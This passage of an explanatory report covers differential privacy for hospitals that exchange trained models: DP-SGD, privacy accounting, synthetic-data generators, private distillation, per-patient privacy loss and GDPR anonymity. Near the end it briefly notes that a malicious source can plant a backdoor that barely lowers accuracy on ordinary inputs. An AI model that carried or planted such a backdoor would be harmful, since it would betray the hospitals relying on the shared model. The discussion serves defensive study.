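2. It computes the gradient gᵢ of each record in the batch separately.
3. It clips every gradient to a maximum length C, keeping its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients, then adds to every entry of the sum a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
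5. It divides the result by the expected batch size B, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and draws the next batch.
6. After the last step, it calculates the total ε for a chosen δ from σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps.

With step size η, one update of the weights w is

w ← w − (η / B) · (Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

Suppose a model has two weights and the clipping threshold C is 1. A typical patient's gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5 and is unchanged by clipping. A patient with a miscoded outcome has the gradient (30, 40), which has length 50 and is clipped to (0.6, 0.8). Clipping reduces the miscoded patient's influence from 100 times that of the typical patient to twice. No patient can now shift the sum of the gradients by more than 1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each entry of the sum largely hides such a shift, but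 has little effect on the sum when hundreds of patients' gradients point in a similar direction.

The noise reduces accuracy more in larger models, because separate noise is added to every weight. With a million weights and σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 1,000 C, while the sum of 100 clipped gradients has a length of at most 100 C. Most of this noise points in directions that have little to do with the task, and some of it cancels over many steps. A method that adds noise to only a few hundred numbers still starts with a large advantage.

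Batch-normalisation layers are unsuitable for DP-SGD because they store averages computed from the private records without noise, and they make each record's gradient depend on the other records in its batch. A hospital that trains with DP-SGD therefore normally uses a network without them. If the receiving hospital wants to generate instances by inverting the model, it then has no stored statistics to match, as with transformers.

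To calculate the total ε, the hospital has to track how the privacy loss builds up. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, define the loss for a released output Y as

L = ln(P[Y | D] / P[Y | D′])

where D and D′ differ by one record. L is random because Y is random. A positive value is evidence for D and a negative value is evidence for D′. The losses from successive steps add up. The simple composition rule adds the worst value that each step allows, while a privacy accountant works with the whole distribution of L.

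The difference can be large. Suppose a hospital uses all 4,000 of its records in each of 100 steps and adds noise of 50 times the clipping limit. After it divides the sum by 4,000, the noise in each entry is about 1% of that limit. The privacy loss in one step averages 0.0002, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Over 100 steps, the average grows to 0.02, but the standard deviation grows only to 0.2 because positive and negative losses partly cancel. With δ at one in 100,000, the total ε is about 0.7, compared with about 8 under the simple rule.

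Training on random batches lowers the total privacy loss further, because an attacker does not know which steps used a given record. If a release satisfies ε = 1 for the records it uses, and each record has a 1% chance of being used, the loss falls to ln(1 + 0.01 · (e − 1)), or about 0.017. This calculation requires a separate random draw for each record. Sarwate and colleagues warn that many programs shuffle the records and go through them in order, but report the ε for random draws. One well-known library draws the records correctly, but only for datasets that fit in memory. A hospital that trains several models to find good settings also has to count the privacy loss from the earlier runs, since they influenced what it released.

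### What the receiving hospital may do with the result

Under the post-processing rule, a receiving hospital can generate any number of instances from a private model and pass them on without weakening the guarantee for the source's patients. The proof is short. If F is whatever the receiver does with the released model M(D), then the result F(M(D)) falls in a set S exactly when M(D) falls in the set of models that F maps into S. The inequality that defines differential privacy holds for M(D) and that set, so it also holds for F(M(D)) and S. If F involves random choices, the same argument applies to each possible choice.

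The guarantee suits model exchange well because the source hospital does not have to predict how others will use its model, limit the number of queries or keep track of third parties. In PATE, by contrast, every new label from the teachers adds to the privacy loss.

Hoefler and colleagues drew images from one set of noisy statistics and trained classifiers on them. Accuracy was about 39% with 1,000 images and about 62% with 10,000. Further images hardly helped, because the noisy statistics contained no more information.

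Differential privacy caps the share of members that an attack can find at a given false-positive rate. Sarwate and colleagues add a second limit, which matters for an attacker who wants to find nearly everyone:

false-positive rate + exp(ε) · share of members missed ≥ 1 − δ

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who finds 95% of the members must also flag at least 86% of the non-members. A hospital's managers can judge figures like these more easily than a value of ε. Sarwate and colleagues cite evidence that choosing the noise to meet a target for attack risk, rather than for ε, can also give noticeably more accurate results.

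### Noise in the classifier or in the generator

The most direct option is to train the shared classifier itself with DP-SGD, which requires no public data, trusted server or other institution. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several versions. On handwritten digits, basic DP-SGD reached 95.00% accuracy at ε = 2, compared with 99.21% for an unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, also at ε = 2, basic DP-SGD reached 66.23% and a variant reached 85.97%. The gap between the two CIFAR-10 results suggests that the network and training settings matter as much as ε. In Zhao and Zhang's attacks, private classifiers with accuracies of 83% and 90% leaked far less than a data-free student did.

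A private classifier performs only the task for which the source trained it. *SGDE* (Lomurno, Archetti and colleagues, 2021) adds the noise to generators instead, so that each receiver can decide how to use the generated instances. Each institution trains one generator per class, a variational autoencoder, on its own records with a private version of a common training algorithm. It sends only the decoders and their ε to a server. Members then download the decoders they want and generate equal numbers of instances for each class.

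Lomurno and colleagues divided each of seven datasets at random among 20 institutions and required ε of at most 1.5. The table gives test accuracy for five of the datasets. Federated averaging had no privacy protection.

| Dataset | Own records only | Federated averaging | SGDE instances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.76% | 99.08% | 98.49% |
| Pictures of clothing | 85.97% | 87.94% | 88.13% |
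| Breast cancer | 89.42% | 91.86% | 93.02% |
| Wine | 92.57% | 90.23% | 97.79% |
| Census records (Adult) | 80.87% | 76.47% | 79.00% |

On the census records, SGDE was less accurate than training alone but had a higher F1 score (60.21 versus 50.14). Training on equal numbers of examples from each class makes a classifier predict the rarer class more often, so it finds more members of that class but also raises more false alarms. A hospital that cares most about finding emergencies might accept the extra false alarms.

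The comparison with federated averaging is weak evidence. When institutions hold random shares of one dataset, averaging simple models should do at least as well as training on a twentieth of the data. Averaging did worse on the wine and census records, which suggests that the researchers had not tuned it well. The image results also depend on public data, because all the image classifiers used layers from a network that others had trained on photographs as their starting point.

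SGDE requires δ to be far below one divided by the number of records in the class, which is a loose limit for small classes. The breast cancer dataset has 569 records, so each institution trained on about 26, with perhaps ten in the smaller class. For ten records, a δ of 0.01 would satisfy the rule. At ε = 1.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack could then identify up to 1.45% of members, compared with 0.45% if δ were negligible. The guarantee alone therefore does not support Lomurno and colleagues' claim that their settings make attacks no better than random guessing.

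### Noise in the teacher's answers

A hospital may already have a good model that it trained without any protection. Liu and colleagues propose a way to turn it into a private one without going back to the records. A generator makes the inputs, as in other data-free distillation, and the noise goes into the teacher's answers:

1. The generator makes a batch of synthetic instances, which both teacher and student score.
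2. The hospital calculates how the student's scores would have to change to match the teacher's better. For a ten-class task, this is a list of ten numbers per instance.
3. It keeps only the few largest entries, rescales the list to a small fixed length β and adds normal noise.
4. It shifts the student's scores by the noisy list and uses the result as the instance's label.
5. The student trains on these labels, and the generator trains against the student.

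The noise is added to ten numbers per instance instead of every weight in a network. Training the generator against the student, as in the last step, keeps the teacher's exact answers from the generator, so the hospital can release the generator as well. Training it against the teacher instead raised the student's accuracy on digits from 95.85% to 97.93%, but left the generator without a privacy guarantee.

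| Task | Teacher | Student at ε = 1 | Student at ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.21% | 96.03% | 97.85% |
| Pictures of clothing | 91.02% | 83.97% | 90.08% |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces | 88.68% | 79.21% | 83.02% |
| Small medical images (MedMNIST) | not given | 81.25% | 86.01% |
| Chest X-rays (COVIDx) | not given | 74.11% | 81.73% |

At ε = 0.1, accuracy on digits fell to 29.19%. The researchers report that converting one network took only 33 minutes on three graphics processors.

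The values of ε in this table are uncertain because the published noise formula does not match the proof. The formula adds noise with standard deviation σβ, but the proof assumes a standard deviation of σ. For the published β values of 0.001 and 0.005, the proof therefore assumes 1,000 and 200 times as much noise as the formula adds. A hospital should not rely on the stated guarantee until someone establishes how much noise the experiments used and recalculates the total ε.

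A second version of the method protects only the labels in the private data, using randomised response, in which the hospital has a known probability of replacing the teacher's answer with another class. The digit student reached 97.62% accuracy at ε = 1. The proof for this version compares two sets of answers that differ for one synthetic instance. But a single private record can change the teacher's answers for many instances, so this ε does not limit what all the answers together reveal about that record.

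In either version, the guarantee covers the student and possibly the generator, but never the teacher, so the source hospital has to do the conversion itself, send the student and keep the original weights.

Liu and colleagues also adapted the method for several institutions. A server generates the instances, and each institution returns noisy answers from its own teacher. The server never receives a teacher or an exact answer, so nobody has to trust it. With five institutions and a stated ε of 10, the student reached 71.12% on CIFAR-10, while DENSE, which adds no noise, reached 62.19% on the same data split. DENSE also differs in needing only one exchange, whereas the institutions in Liu and colleagues' method answer new questions in every round.

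### Noise in one set of totals

Hoefler and colleagues designed their 2026 method around a single private release. No institution trains a model. Each one runs its images through a public autoencoder, a pretrained network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. In the main tests the list had 128 numbers. The exchange then has five steps:

1. Each institution clips every list to a maximum length R.
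2. For each class, it adds up the lists, the products of every pair of numbers in each list, and the number of images.
3. The server receives only the totals over all institutions, through secure aggregation.
4. The server adds normal noise to the totals, spending half of ε on the sums and half on the products.
5. From the noisy totals it calculates a mean and a covariance for each class, draws new lists from a normal distribution with these values, and turns them into images.

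R depends on the design of the autoencoder and not on the patients' images, so choosing it reveals nothing about them. Each institution sends about 330 kilobytes, and processing 1,000 images takes one to two seconds on a graphics processor.

The researchers set ε to 10 and divided the data among 20 institutions. Classifiers trained on the synthetic images correctly classified about 81% of satellite images, 75% of microscope images of blood cells, and 62% of images from ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Without noise, accuracy on ImageNette was about 65%. The results hardly changed when classes were divided more unevenly among institutions or when there were 1,000 institutions, because totals do not depend on how the records are divided.

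When the noise is added matters a lot. If each of 20 hospitals adds noise with standard deviation s to its own sum, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 4.5 s, while a server that adds noise once needs only s. Hoefler and colleagues used DP-SGD to adapt a diffusion model, pretrained on ImageNet, to private images. With all the blood-cell images in one place, accuracy was 80.06%. It fell to 19.76% when 20 institutions each adapted their own copy of the model to a share of the images.

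Adding noise only once requires a server that everyone trusts. Secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution, but the server still has the exact totals before it adds the noise. The researchers leave for later work an alternative in which the institutions add the noise jointly, so that no one sees the exact totals.

An ε of 10 is also a weak guarantee and does not by itself rule out a highly successful attack. With the stronger guarantee of ε = 1, accuracy on ImageNette fell to about 25%. A membership inference attack on the ε = 10 version had an AUC of 0.501, equivalent to guessing. The real leakage is therefore probably much smaller than the formal limit, but the hospitals would again be relying on the failure of an attack rather than on the formal guarantee.

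| Where the noise goes | Test | Stated ε | Accuracy | Unprotected comparison | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier (DP-SGD) | Digits | 2 | 95.00% | 99.21% | Correct random sampling |
| Generators (SGDE) | Digits | up to 1.5 | 98.49% | 99.08% | Pretrained layers in the classifier |
| Teacher's answers | Digits | 1, uncertain | 96.03% | 99.21% | Keeping the teacher secret |
| Totals for each class | ImageNette | 10 | about 62% | about 65% | A trusted server, public labels and a pretrained autoencoder |

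The results in the table cannot be ranked against each other, because the tests, the comparisons and the number of institutions all differ. The table does show that the good results depend heavily on public pretrained models, which leave less to learn in the private step. However, the private data must resemble the public data closely enough, and the guarantee covers only the records used in the private step. If a patient's scan is also in the public collection, the pretrained model may reveal it. ImageNette is an especially favourable test because it is a subset of ImageNet, on which image autoencoders are often trained. The blood-cell results better indicate what a hospital could expect.

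A hospital with a small table may not need a pretrained model. For three outcomes and 20 features, the per-class totals come to 693 numbers, far fewer than the weights of a typical network. The hospital could add noise directly to those totals if a normal distribution describes each class well enough for its purpose.

### Patients with more than one record

All these values of ε apply to one record, but a patient cares about everything the hospital has recorded about them. Suppose a hospital guarantees ε = 1 per admission, and a patient has five admissions. Removing one admission can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7, so removing all five, one after another, can change it by a factor of up to e⁵, about 148. δ also grows, to about 86 times its original value.

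The same patient's risk also grows if several hospitals share models. If the patient has one record at each of three hospitals, and each hospital guarantees ε = 1, the total ε is 3. The last column of the table gives the smallest share of non-members that an attacker would have to flag as members to find 95% of members in the same position, ignoring δ.

| The patient's records | Total ε | Largest change in probability | Non-members flagged |
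|---|---|---|---|
| One at one hospital | 1 | 2.7 times | 86% |
| One at each of three hospitals | 3 | 20 times | 4.7% |
| Five at one hospital | 5 | 148 times | 0.64% |
| Five at each of three hospitals | 15 | 3.3 million times | 0.00003% |

These are limits on the best possible attack, and real attacks may be much less successful. But a hospital that advertises ε = 1 gives its most frequent patients almost none of the protection a reader would expect from that value.

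A hospital can avoid the problem by making the patient, rather than the record, the unit of privacy. In DP-SGD, it samples patients for each batch and adds up each patient's gradients before clipping, so no patient can shift the sum by more than the clipping limit C, regardless of their number of admissions. Alternatively, it can keep at most five records per patient and aim for ε = 0.2 per record, which takes roughly five times as much noise. Both methods discard information about people who are often in hospital, which is the most important information for predicting emergency readmissions.

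No single hospital can correct for the way a patient's privacy loss adds up across hospitals, because it usually does not know where else its patients have been. The hospitals can agree in advance on smaller privacy budgets, such as a third each. Adding the noise only once, at a central server, does not solve the problem, because a patient with a record at each of three hospitals contributes three records to the same total. Patients who attend only one hospital are unaffected by the other hospitals' releases, which do not use their data.

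Model updates also add to the total ε. A hospital that retrains on all its records every year and sends out each new model at ε = 1 reaches a total of 5 after five years for a patient whose record was included from the start.

### What a sound guarantee leaves open

As Dwork and Roth's smoking example shows, differential privacy does not hide facts about groups of people. A more accurate model reveals such facts more reliably. Hospitals share models to learn these facts, so carefully adding noise will not remove the risk of revealing them.

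Secrets about the institution are hardly better protected. At ε = 1, a hospital can publish its number of deaths with a typical error of about one. For 4,000 patients, that reveals the death rate to within about 0.03 percentage points. SGDE labels every set of generators with the institution that trained it, so members can compare hospitals by generating synthetic patients from each set. Hoefler and colleagues hide each institution's figures inside a total, but if only two hospitals take part, either can subtract its own contribution to estimate the other's. A formal guarantee for a whole hospital would need enough noise to hide all its records at once, which is realistic only in a very large federation.

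Noise also harms rare groups most. With Hoefler and colleagues' settings, the noise added to each number in a class's sum has a standard deviation of about 62. The server divides the sum by the number of images in the class. For 950 images, roughly the size of an ImageNette class, the error in the mean is 0.07, while the numbers normally vary by about 1. For a disease with 20 images, the error is 3.1, so the synthetic images would show mostly noise. At ε = 1, both errors would be about eight times as large. Hoefler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and regard it as inherent in noise that has to cover the worst case.

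DP-SGD has the same difficulty for an additional reason. Records of patients with rare diseases tend to produce large gradients because the model predicts them badly, and clipping shortens large gradients most. A private model therefore learns least from the records that are easiest to identify in an unprotected model. A receiving hospital that wants help with a disease it rarely sees may get little from a well-protected model. It can find this out only by testing the model separately on patients with that disease, because average accuracy may still be high.

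Differential privacy does not make a shared model safe for the receiving hospital. A malicious source can plant a backdoor in a model that fully protects the source's patients. Lomurno and colleagues argue that members would notice a poisoned generator because their classifiers' accuracy would drop, but the backdoors in the previous section barely reduced accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### When a shared model counts as anonymous

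The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, but not anonymous data. If a model contains personal data, a hospital needs a legal basis to send the model to another hospital, and extra conditions apply to health data.

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone will extract personal data about people in the training set from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. Useful evidence includes resistance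 to membership inference and reconstruction, good documentation, and differentially private training, though the Board set no threshold for ε.

Given the attacks on models trained without differential privacy, a hospital would struggle to show that such a model's weights pass the legal test. A small ε per patient would be strong evidence that a model passes, but would not automatically be enough.

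The EU's Court of Justice refined the meaning of personal data in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had replaced names with codes before it passed comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors to a consultancy. The Court held that whether such data are personal for a recipient depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. But the SRB's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the data were personal for the SRB when it collected them, not on whether they were personal for the consultancy. The Court did not rule on model weights, but by analogy a model could be personal data for the source hospital and anonymous for a distant clinic. A neighbouring hospital with many of the same patients would have a weaker case for treating the model as anonymous.

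The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of the package described in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its draft would add to the definition of personal data a test based on each organisation's own means of identifying people. In October 2026, the member states' governments agreed a position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They had yet to negotiate with the European Parliament, where noyb's *Ranking* counts more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and online privacy. On 19 November 2026, a coalition was still urging legislators not to weaken citizens' rights, according to LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026). For now,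 hospitals have to apply the existing definition as the Court has interpreted it.
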